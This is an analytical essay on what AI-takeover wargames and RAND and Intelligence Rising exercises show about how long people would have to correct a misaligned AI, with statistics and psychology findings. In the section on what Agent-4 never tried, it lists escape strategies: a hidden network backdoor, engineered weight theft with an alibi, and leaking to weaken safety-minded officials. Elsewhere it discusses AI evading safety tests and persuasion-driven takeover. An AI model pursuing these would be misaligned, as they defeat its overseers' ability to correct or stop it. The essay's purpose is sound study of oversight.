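So a change of role can turn an easy win into an easy defeat, and a different starting date might have done the same. Any report that people in such a game had, say, four months to correct the AI should also state which government was competent and when play began. The Plan A result isn't independent support for Plan A, because the organisers gave the American government the attitude and skill that the plan needs, and tabletop exercises had helped inform the plan.

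Two games are too few to show how much the role mattered. The AI player draws new goals each game, and in the Optimal China game the AI sought power strongly, within some ethical limits. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, pushing for a deal early, and wanted to try the setup again. If the humans had an even chance of winning under both setups, they would win the first game and lose the second a quarter of the time by luck alone. Kwa's explanation is more useful than the results, because people who study China can assess it without playing the game.

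In the Optimal China game, the American companies' safety tests also failed to detect the misalignment. The tests mainly checked for blatantly bad actions, which this AI would have avoided. The companies therefore never had evidence good enough to act on, and extra months would not have helped unless someone had used them to design better tests.

Dice can affect the outcome as much as roles do. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes playing OpenAI in an earlier version of the game at a conference in Berkeley. The game ended well, but only because the dice roll for the AIs' goals had made them almost perfectly moral. The players agreed to a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and he thought misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz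 recalls a game at the same conference in which the United States and China went to war even though the AIs were fairly benign.

The list of roles may push players towards such a war. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* (2026), by a game designer who had tried a similar game called The Endgame, says that having only two states may presuppose conflict between them. Animal advocates who adapted the AI Futures exercise in 2025 found that every run moved towards a confrontation between the United States and China. This agreement is less striking because the runs were not independent, as they all inherited a contest between the same two powers.

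### Playing a mind cleverer than one's own

In Adler's game, the AI was supposed to become much cleverer than any person, but Adler had to come up with its plans. "I'm not actually a superintelligence," Adler wrote, and his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be.

In one month, Agent-4's 300,000 copies, running at about 50 times human speed, can do as much thinking as 15 million people, while the person playing Agent-4 has half an hour. Most of the copies would be busy with research, and more thinking doesn't always produce a better plan, but a human player will miss options that Agent-4 would find.

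This makes an AI win more informative than a human win. If the humans win, the AI player may have overlooked a winning move. But if the AI player finds a way to escape in half an hour, a more capable AI could probably find it too. The value of an AI win as evidence still depends on whether the facilitator was right that the escape would work.

Organisers can compensate by ruling that the AI succeeds at things its player could not do, but then the outcome depends on their beliefs about AI instead of the player's skill. Persuasion is the clearest case. Kwa came away from the games thinking an AI could take over by persuasion quite early, since past a certain point everyone important has to rely on AI advisers, but he wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. Mowshowitz found that his game depended heavily on when superhuman persuasion emerged. At the same conference,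 he argued with people who thought humans were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. If one of them had facilitated the game, the players would probably have had more time.

Several designs might narrow the gap. In *The Treacherous Turn is finished* (2023), Kokotajlo recommended a role-playing game in which several people jointly play one misaligned AI. A reader of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, since a crowd can consider far more than the few people in the room. The designer suggested giving the AI players new powers as better models appear, until they become almost unstoppable at around "Tier 6". That would capture how suddenly the danger might grow, but it would also mean that the rules set the point of no return.

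An AI could also play this role. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which people from NATO countries played against a Russian side run by an off-the-shelf AI system with a little extra prompting. Each turn, the AI weighed trade-offs and made national decisions using a model of Russia's priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. An AI player can examine more options than a person can in half an hour. However, designers can base a model of Russia on decades of Russian behaviour but have no such record for a misaligned superintelligence. A current AI playing a far more capable one also faces Adler's problem, though perhaps to a smaller degree.

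### Quick rulings, low stakes and volunteers

Facilitators have to decide quickly what players' actions achieve and how long they take. If the company's players say they will retrain the suspect model, the facilitator has perhaps a minute to decide whether this takes three weeks or nine months, and whether it works. Alignment researchers would disagree about both. One person who had played the AI Futures game and The Endgame wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but felt that both games depended on the quick calls a game master had time to make.

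These rulings matter even more when a game doesn't limit resources. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* reports that in The Endgame, a company could declare that it was releasing a new model, and China could declare a cyberattack. Only the players' imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion limited what they could do. The designer wanted each action to use up resources such as computing power, talent or money. If corrections worked this way, a company with ten alignment researchers could not audit one model and rebuild another in the same month.

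Players also know that they are in a game. A chief executive who stops the most valuable model in the world risks a lawsuit and the company's future, while someone playing that executive risks only brief embarrassment. This could make players too willing to pause, or it could make them reckless, because conflict is more entertaining to play. Many try to do what their character would do, so their choices also depend on guesses about that character. Mowshowitz, who played Sam Altman, gave little attention to alignment because he didn't think Altman would have given it more. His choices are therefore evidence of what he believed about Altman. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that wargames are still arguably more realistic than surveys, because players' decisions have consequences within the game. That seems right up to a point, and controlled experiments can test how far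 it holds.

The players are also volunteers. They have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists, so some of them know the real institutions well. But people who volunteer to simulate an AI takeover probably find one more plausible than their colleagues do. Many have also read *AI 2027* before they play. Parzival asked players to spend at least ten minutes on its website beforehand, and the Montréal organisers recommended it as background reading. *AI 2027* was itself informed by more than a dozen earlier exercises, so a game that unfolds like the scenario is only weak confirmation of either.

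Results might depend on who plays. Someone told Mowshowitz that the one time people with something like a national security background played, the game was rather hopeful in key ways. He wanted to know whether that would happen again. This is an obvious thing to test because such people would be involved in a real crisis.

### What Agent-4 never tried

One exchange about *AI 2027* shows how these limits affect the evidence. A reader objected that Agent-4's passivity in the slowdown ending was risky for Agent-4 too, and named three relatively safe things it could have done:

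- plant a hidden way back into the company's network, so that it could escape even after a shutdown
- let a competitor steal its weights or design secrets, and claim if caught that attack is easier than defence
- influence the politics, for instance by leaking wrongdoing by committee members who favoured safety, or by giving better advice to those who wanted to press on.

Kokotajlo replied that none of this had happened in the project's wargames, though he allowed that this might be "lack of imagination on the part of our players". He found the strategies plausible but doubted that they were all low-risk. The hidden way back and the theft seemed riskier to him than the political influence. He had already suggested that political influence might make the slowdown ending less likely. He also called the objection the best the project had received.

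He was right to be cautious about the wargames. Suppose the project had run 30 games and the AI player had the same independent chance of arranging a theft in each. Seeing no theft would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance as high as about 10% per game, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. If only 10 of the games had put a misaligned AI in a position like Agent-4's, the figure would rise to about 26%.

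Those figures also describe only what human players do. A player might not think of planting a hidden way back into a network, might not know how, or might expect the facilitator to disallow it. None of these reasons would apply to an AI that is better at hacking than any person and helps to run the company's security. If players never make a move, that is good evidence that the move is a bad idea only if they would probably have tried it if it were a good one.

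In the AI Futures Project story from January 2026, Agent-4 lets hackers steal a copy of it, a move missing from the games. It prefers this to copying itself out of the company, because an escape would leave it with little computing power, no powerful allies and no alibi if someone caught it. Someone who had relied on the games to rule out the theft would have expected about two months to correct the mistake, instead of a week at most.

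### What the organisers get from the games

The organisers value both the games and the written story for forcing them to be concrete. In a game, a player who wants the government to step in has to say which official does what, and the other players then respond. The organisers report that many players have also found the exercise helpful.

In Mowshowitz's game, OpenAI tried to take its worries about alignment to the President, but the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and never responded. This wasn't written into the rules. It suggests a delay that planners could easily overlook, because a warning about AI may arrive during another crisis, perhaps one that AI has caused. The game can't show how long the delay would be, but a government can decide in advance who handles such warnings when the President is busy.

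Kwa's Optimal China game produced similar discoveries. During a power struggle inside an American company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. Real companies could find out today who that would be. Later, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then mattered more, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to what remained. Both observations follow from the situation once someone has noticed them, so they stay useful even if the game was unrealistic in other ways.

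Organisers can also make use of the dependence on the setup by varying it on purpose. To separate the two explanations for China's defeat, they could run four versions of the game, in which either the American or the Chinese government is cautious and competent, and play starts either 9 or 24 months before superintelligence. The AI's goals would stay the same. Playing each version five times would make 20 games. At four hours and 8 to 14 people per game, that is 80 hours of play and 160 to 280 places to fill. This is a lot of work, but the project has already run more than 20 games.

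An online version would make the game easier to repeat. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025) proposes one in which language models could play the other characters, with the eventual goal of reaching millions of players. Software could record every move. However, the results would also depend on how a particular model plays a President, which would need testing too.

### Records that would turn games into data

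Outsiders can currently learn little about the games beyond players' recollections and the organisers' summary. One volunteer for the online version found "precious little mechanical information" in the summary and asked for a write-up of the mechanics. Other groups have published more. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games, and the research organisation RAND ran one crisis scenario four times with different participants.

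For the correction window, a useful record of each game would contain:

- the version of the rules, the starting date, the odds for the AI's goals and the goals it drew
- each player's profession, and their views on AI risk before play
- every attempted action, with the real time and the scenario date
- every ruling by the facilitator, with the odds they gave before rolling any dice and a sentence explaining why
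- a private note from the AI player each turn, saying what it was hiding and whether the humans could still stop it.

The private notes matter most because the other players often can't tell when they have lost. Suppose the safety team shows the chief executive strong evidence in week 10, and the company shuts the AI down in week 16. The players would probably remember the game as a success. But if the AI player's note for week 14 reads "copies now running abroad, they can't get them all", the players had only four weeks to act on the evidence and needed at least six.

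The record would also show how the four-week window came about. If the facilitator gave the AI's escape a 50% chance and the die roll let it succeed, the window would have been longer in half of all replays of the same game. A second facilitator could set their own odds for each contested action in the log, without seeing the first set, to show how much the result depended on who ran the game. Organisers would need to publish every game they ran, including the dull ones and those that ran out of time, because players tend to write about the games that surprised them.

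## The same game run many times: RAND's crisis games and Intelligence Rising

One stubborn player or one die roll can decide a single game. The simplest way to find out how much the result depended on such things is to run the game again with other people, and two teams have done this with AI games. RAND has run the same crisis scenarios with successive groups of officials and analysts. The makers of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, have drawn lessons from 43 games over about four years.

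### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation from players. They acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security, while a facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their assigned office but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

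In the first turn, the committee learns of a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, an expert tells the committee that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The committee recommends a new response and reconsiders its earlier one.

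RAND wanted at least ten players in each run and got between 11 and 14.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
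| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Everyone in run 4 had worked in government, while nine of the twelve players in run 3 were junior analysts. Agreement between those two groups would be more informative than agreement between runs 1 and 2, which both had a majority of analysts. Overall, two-thirds of the players were analysts, so most of these committees were not made up of people who would attend the real meeting.

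### The scripted week

RAND's designers chose the week between the turns, so it doesn't measure how long it would take to identify a rogue AI. The expert names the culprit on day 7 whether the committee spent the first turn organising an investigation or arguing about China. A real investigation might take a day or a year, and the agencies involved might never agree. The players also receive the answer as a confirmed fact, so they never have to decide how much evidence is enough.

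The exercise can't measure how long a halt takes either. Players recommend shutting systems down, but no engineer tries to do it, and the game ends before anyone would know whether a shutdown had worked.

The exercise doesn't show when the agents' spread became irreversible. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far by the second turn. Suppose they were right, and the spread became irreversible on day 4. The evidence would then have arrived three days too late for any committee to reverse it. If the designers had let the expert name the culprit on day 2, the same committee would have had two days to act.

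The players' decision time is the only part of the response that the exercise could in principle observe, and the timetable limits even that. With two turns in two hours, 11 to 14 people have four or five minutes each per turn, before subtracting time for briefings. They stop when the facilitator moves on, whereas a real committee could meet again the next morning.

### What the four committees concluded

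Players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a response based on a wrong guess would be hard to reverse.

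The designers prompted only part of this finding. They did not reveal the culprit and invited players to discuss who it was, so it is unsurprising that all four groups did. But the players worked out for themselves that the best responses were incompatible. People may therefore lose time for correction in two ways. They may wait until they know who is responsible, or they may act early against the wrong party and then have to win back the cooperation they need.

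Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which a government could begin before it knew the culprit. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Fear of further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

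All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down the vulnerable systems on a large scale. Players did not know which systems were most at risk, which ones the government could switch off, or what would happen to the people who relied on them. Private companies make and run most of this equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might ignore a command to stop. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

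The players wanted much of the work done before any crisis: a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, backups for critical infrastructure, people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and a back channel to China already in place. However, the exercise was meant to find out which capabilities and plans players thought the country needed, and notetakers listened for these even when players only implied them. Almost any group would have produced a list, so the contents of the lists are more informative than the agreement among all four groups on wanting advance plans, which is weak evidence.

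Some ideas came up in only some runs. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and disagreed about whether civilians should be encouraged to destroy dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, which the government would need to coordinate everything else. If RAND had run the exercise just once, with one of these groups picked at random, it would have had a 75% chance of missing the point about the networks.

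Smith and colleagues based their findings on written notes, which analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed. They report which points came up in every run and which in one or two, but not how many players held each view. They also slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. That probably improved the later sessions, but it means the four committees did not face exactly the same crisis.

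### The rest of the series

Robot Insurgency belongs to a series called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In autumn 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, in which players had spent more than 1,400 hours combined. Runs averaged about 13 players, and scenarios averaged fewer than six runs each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the latest total in the "hundreds".

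*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, November 2026) covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every one, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. That is a claim about response time, but the players couldn't have discovered the speed of the disruption by playing. It must have come from the briefing or from what they already believed. The games also cover two scenarios, so they are not 26 repeats of the same one.

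A third set of games is more directly relevant to the correction window. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks the government for support. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

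So response time may depend on how long people think they have. A government that thinks it has two weeks may skip reviews it would insist on if it thought it had six months. A planner who adds up the normal length of each review could overestimate how long an urgent response would take and underestimate the risk of acting on a false alarm.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of another scenario, in which an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. The 119 participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Earlier detection would lengthen the correction window, but the participants' preference for it isn't evidence of how many days it would add.

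RAND has also used the method with different players and a different script. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, which removed the government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

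The European officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They wanted to set thresholds in advance and have their own experts assess the model, instead of relying on the developer's account. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The designers decided what the model could do and how the crisis would escalate, but the officials' uncertainty about when to declare an emergency probably reflects something about their governments.

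### Intelligence Rising

In RAND's exercises, the second turn presents the same new facts whatever the players did in the first, but in Intelligence Rising, players' decisions change what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games they facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, an average of about four and a half hours each.

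In the basic version, four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to use its AI research capacity. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides the outcomes of all these choices at once, using the teams' scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.

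Research follows a technology tree that the designers drew up in advance. The top level is radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team reaches that level and deploys its system, a die roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

The three facilitators each listed their observations independently, then grouped them into twelve clusters in a discussion led by a colleague who had not run any of the games. They also recorded the rules connected with each pattern, which makes it easier to tell what the players contributed. Some of the most relevant patterns are below.

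| What tended to happen | What the rules contributed |
|---|---|
| Teams hacked each other and stole research | Each team had a cyber power score and could act in secret |
| Several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn | Teams could build on published research, and the facilitator could introduce an independent discovery |
| In quite a few games, the team or bloc in second place attacked the leader | The victory conditions made losing the race costly, and teams had military and cyber power to use |
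| Governments reacted late, and global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | AI products created new problems each turn, and companies outpaced any government that did not act early |
| Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team usually broke them | In some games, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply or cheat |
| Elections disrupted American strategy | The United States held an election every two turns, with a die roll affecting the result |

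The rules made some of these results much easier to reach than others, though they did not force any of them. A government could regulate early, and a team asked whether it would cheat could say no. Governments usually fell behind companies, but the designers intended that, so the result mostly shows that the game worked as planned.

The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, because they wanted players to experience rapid change and because a shorter timeline kept the world politically familiar. Real progress later turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to those forecasts. This supports the assumption, but the designers learned it by watching events and could not have learned it by running more games.

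Each turn in Intelligence Rising represents two years, so the eight weeks that people have to stop Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would take up about a thirteenth of a turn. An AI could show signs of misalignment, provoke a dispute and escape within a single turn. People can therefore learn very little about a window of weeks from the game, however many times they play it.

In Intelligence Rising, no team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost all the games. Many of the players knew about the risks, and the companies they played had often lectured governments about AI safety. This result bears on whether people would use the time to correct AI mistakes if they had it.

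Several things may explain this. The choice comes at the end of the game, when a team that waits has little time left to benefit and a rival may be about to deploy its own system. A team also can't undo losing the race, but if it deploys, a die roll gives it some chance that its system will be safe. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a real company can hold back a model over safety concerns, although the stakes were lower than in the last turn of the game.

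Players were never willing to slow down at the very end of a game, but in some games they paused development earlier, before anyone reached the most advanced level, which gave them time to check that the AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they thought the pauses were perhaps less realistic. If real companies behaved the same way, safety measures that depended on a last-minute refusal to deploy would fail, while earlier pauses might still work.

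### The limits its facilitators acknowledge

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and wrote the paper. They say they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They were also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so a pattern that all three noticed does not count as three independent observations.

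Intelligence Rising's facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a client report for about a quarter of the games, but relied heavily on memory for the rest. People tend to remember a dramatic cyberattack better than a dull negotiation. The facilitators describe how often most patterns occurred with phrases such as "quite a few games" instead of counts.

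Players mostly came through word of mouth and from groups already interested in AI. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which is unusually concerned about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their background made their moves better informed, but the games don't show how a typical board or cabinet would behave. Players were mainly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing a Western government or company. The finding that China tended to take safety seriously therefore mostly reflects how Westerners imagine China.

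The game's model of the industry was also incomplete because it focused on large firms, while small start-ups were producing much of the most innovative AI. The facilitators brought in start-ups only as outside shocks.

### What a larger number of runs can rule out

Repeating a game helps separate what one group happened to do from what groups usually do. It also reveals moves that only a few groups would think of. If one group in ten would make a certain move, four runs have a 34% chance of showing it at least once, and 43 runs have a 99% chance.

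The same reasoning shows how much to conclude when something never happens. Suppose an outcome occurs in a fraction p of all the games that people might play, and that the runs are independent. The chance of never seeing it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For four runs, 0.05^(1/4) is about 0.47, so p is about 0.53. An outcome that RAND never saw in its four runs could still occur in just over half of all such games.

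| Independent runs without the outcome | It could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% of games |
| 17 | 16% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound falls quickly at first and then slowly. Increasing the runs from 4 to 25 reduces it by 42 percentage points, while the next 18 runs reduce it by only about 4. With more than about 20 runs, 3/n approximates the bound well.

Conversely, if something happens in all four runs, as the doubts about a shutdown did, its true frequency could be as low as 47%. If it happens in two of the four, as the discussion of public reactions did, a standard 95% interval for its true frequency runs from about 7% to 93%.

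For Intelligence Rising, the number of runs to count depends on the observation. The facilitators offered teams the chance to delay and would probably remember if one had accepted, so it seems fair to use a number close to 43 and conclude that, if the games were independent, fewer than about 7% of such games would include a delay. For a subtler pattern, such as how soon a government noticed a risk, the 17 documented games are a safer basis, and the bound rises to 16%.

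### Why 43 games are fewer than they look

The games were not independent, because they shared rules, facilitators and sources of players. Suppose whether a team delays depends entirely on how the facilitator words the offer. One facilitator might say, "You can wait, but your rival may not," and another, "Your safety team begs you to wait." If each facilitator uses the same words every time, 43 games with three facilitators provide only three independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 7% to 63%.

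The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate an effective number of runs by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per facilitator. ρ measures how much more alike two games are if they have the same facilitator, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). If the 43 games are divided equally between the three facilitators, m is about 14. With an invented value of 0.2 for ρ, the 43 games count as roughly 12 independent ones, and the bound is about 22%. Nobody has measured ρ for Intelligence Rising. Measuring it would require a record of who ran each game and what happened in it.

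This correction accounts for differences between facilitators, but not for features that all the games share. Every group in Robot Insurgency learned the culprit after a week. If RAND ran the scenario a thousand times, every group would still learn it after a week, and the average would be extremely precise but would not be evidence of how long real investigations take.

Recruitment has a similar effect. If everyone who agrees to play already worries about AI, running more games will give a better estimate of how such people play, but it won't show what a chief executive who isn't worried would do.

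Running different scenarios helps only partly. RAND's American and European exercises had different scripts and players but used the same two-turn method, and Gregory Smith is an author of all four of the American reports discussed here. So the exercises vary more than repeats of a single game would, but they are less independent than exercises by teams that had never worked together.

Even if organisers solved all these problems, they would have a reliable frequency only for the game. Suppose exactly 5% of Intelligence Rising teams delay deployment. The designers could probably raise that figure by making an unsafe result more likely on the die roll, or by letting the game continue for another turn, even though nothing in the world had changed. To apply the figure to a real company, someone would have to argue, from evidence outside the game, that the company faces similar odds, rivals and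 rewards.

The organisers mostly avoid concluding that something will probably happen because it happened in most games, but readers are more likely to make that mistake. Girven describes RAND's aim as preparedness, not prediction, and the makers of Intelligence Rising designed it mainly for teaching.

### Which findings hold across groups

Players' doubt that a targeted shutdown would work is probably the most robust finding from Robot Insurgency. It came up in all four runs, including the one with only government players and the one with mostly junior analysts. The briefing suggested a shutdown, but the players gave the reasons it might not work. Officials can easily check this without another game by asking which systems they have the authority and the technical means to switch off. Until they do, the part of the response time that depends on a shutdown is unknown.

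The finding that people lose time working out what they are facing is almost as well supported. American players argued about who was responsible and whether a company's claim to have AGI was true, and the Europeans argued about whether they had a crisis at all. In each case the script created the uncertainty and so determined how much there was to argue about. But the European officials lacked a threshold for what counts as a crisis because their real governments had never agreed on one, not because of the script.

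Dependence on developers for technical information also appears in several games. Robot Insurgency players noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, and the Europeans had to rely on what FlowGPT's developer told them. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to see secrecy in AI research as a serious problem for governments. However, the European exercise's designers assumed that nobody could independently evaluate the model, and Intelligence Rising lets companies do research in secret. The best evidence for this dependence is therefore the number of qualified people governments actually employ.

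Several games also suggest that cooperation is hard to arrange once a crisis has begun. In Intelligence Rising, negotiations near the end usually failed under time pressure. European players found international talks too slow, and every Robot Insurgency group wanted a channel to China to be in place already. Players thus reached similar conclusions under different rules. But the designers set all the deadlines, so the games support starting talks early but don't show how early would be enough.

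The games' designers chose the speed of AI progress in Intelligence Rising, the week in Robot Insurgency, and the AI agents' spread around the world by the second turn. Repeating the games adds no evidence for these assumptions, and none of the games provides an independent estimate of how many days or weeks people would have to correct a fault.

Repetition would be more useful if the organisers changed one of these assumptions between runs. RAND has suggested giving future players the ability to identify the attacker quickly. It could tell half the groups who was responsible on day 1 and the other half on day 7, then compare their recommendations. If 80% of the early groups and 50% of the late ones chose to cooperate with China, RAND would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those 80 or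 so two-hour meetings may be feasible for an organisation that has already run hundreds. The comparison would show how much identifying the attacker sooner changes a committee's recommendations, but not how long investigators would take to do it.

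## Controlled experiments on people who read scenarios and play wargames

In a controlled experiment, the organisers change one thing, assign people at random, and attribute any difference in the results to that change, allowing for chance. RAND could run one by varying how soon its groups learned who was behind an attack. Psychologists have run such experiments on people who read or imagine scenarios, and political scientists have done so with people who play wargames. Most of these experiments concern nuclear crises or everyday forecasts, not AI, but they show how far a story or a set of rules can change what people believe and do.

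### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Two things cannot both happen more often than one of them happens. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A),

and by the same reasoning P(A and B) can't exceed P(B) either. People who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professionals make this mistake. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14%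 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. In a similar test, 245 students gave an average estimate of 2.2% for a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely a cause is to produce an effect than how likely both are to occur, and that the first judgement raises their estimate of the second. In support of this, they told students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. More than half (58%) chose the second option. When that option instead gave the age of another man in the survey, Mr G., only 29% chose it. A story like *AI 2027* consists almost entirely of causal links,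 and each one makes the story more convincing but lowers the chance that all of it happens.

Suppose a story about correcting an AI has five steps. Monitoring catches the fault, researchers convince the executives, the executives tell the government, the government orders a halt, and the repair works. If each step has an 80% chance of happening when the earlier ones do, the whole story has a 0.8⁵ chance, or about 33%. A reader who judges the story by how plausible each step feels could easily conclude that the correction will probably succeed.

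The other 67% is easy to overlook because it is divided among five failures, none with more than a 20% chance. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps over a failure that can come about in many unlikely ways. A detailed story of a successful correction will therefore tend to seem more likely than it is. So will a detailed story of an AI takeover, if the takeover also requires many steps to go right for the AI.

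The Istanbul comparison has a weakness, though, because different people answered the two questions. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might say 0.14%. After reading about a possible invasion, the same forecaster might decide it was a serious risk, raise the estimate for a suspension from any cause to 0.6%, and give 0.47% to the invasion and suspension together, which is consistent with the rule. Some of the threefold gap in Istanbul may therefore have come from learning rather than error. Learning can't explain the heart attack result, because each student compared both statements directly.

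Someone who becomes more worried after reading *AI 2027* may likewise have discovered a real route to disaster, or may just have read a good story. One check is to ask them how likely the outcome is by any route, and how likely the story is. If they give the story the higher probability, they have made a conjunction error. Another is to ask in whole numbers, which makes such errors much rarer, as Tversky and Kahneman were the first to describe. For example, of 100 companies in the situation above, 80 catch the fault, 64 also convince their executives, 51 get as far as telling the government, 41 receive an order to halt, and 33 complete the repair.

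### What imagining an outcome does

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without new information. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Explaining an event has a similar effect. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life. Explaining the event made it seem more likely, even to people who knew it was hypothetical.

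Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. This raised the students' estimates of their own risk when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but trying to imagine vague and unfamiliar symptoms lowered the estimates. Scenario readers may therefore overrate dangers that are easy to picture, such as hackers stealing a model, and underrate a gradual loss of supervision in which little seems to happen.

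Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, tested scenario exercises on some of those experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through different possible futures for Canada and for Japan. As they considered more of the possibilities in detail, they found more of them likely, until their probabilities added up to more than 100%. The experts who drew on many different ideas, and who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most, because being open-minded made it easier for them to see how each scenario could come true.

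Writing several more scenarios may not correct for the effect of a vivid one. A reader might study three stories, in which people have less than a month, one to six months, and more than six months to correct an AI. After reading each story, the reader judges how likely it is, giving 50%, 45% and 40%. These add up to 135%, so at least one is too high. Scaling them down to add up to 100% gives about 37%, 33% and 30%, but this is right only if all three stories inflated the reader's estimates by the same proportion, and the best-written one probably inflated them more.

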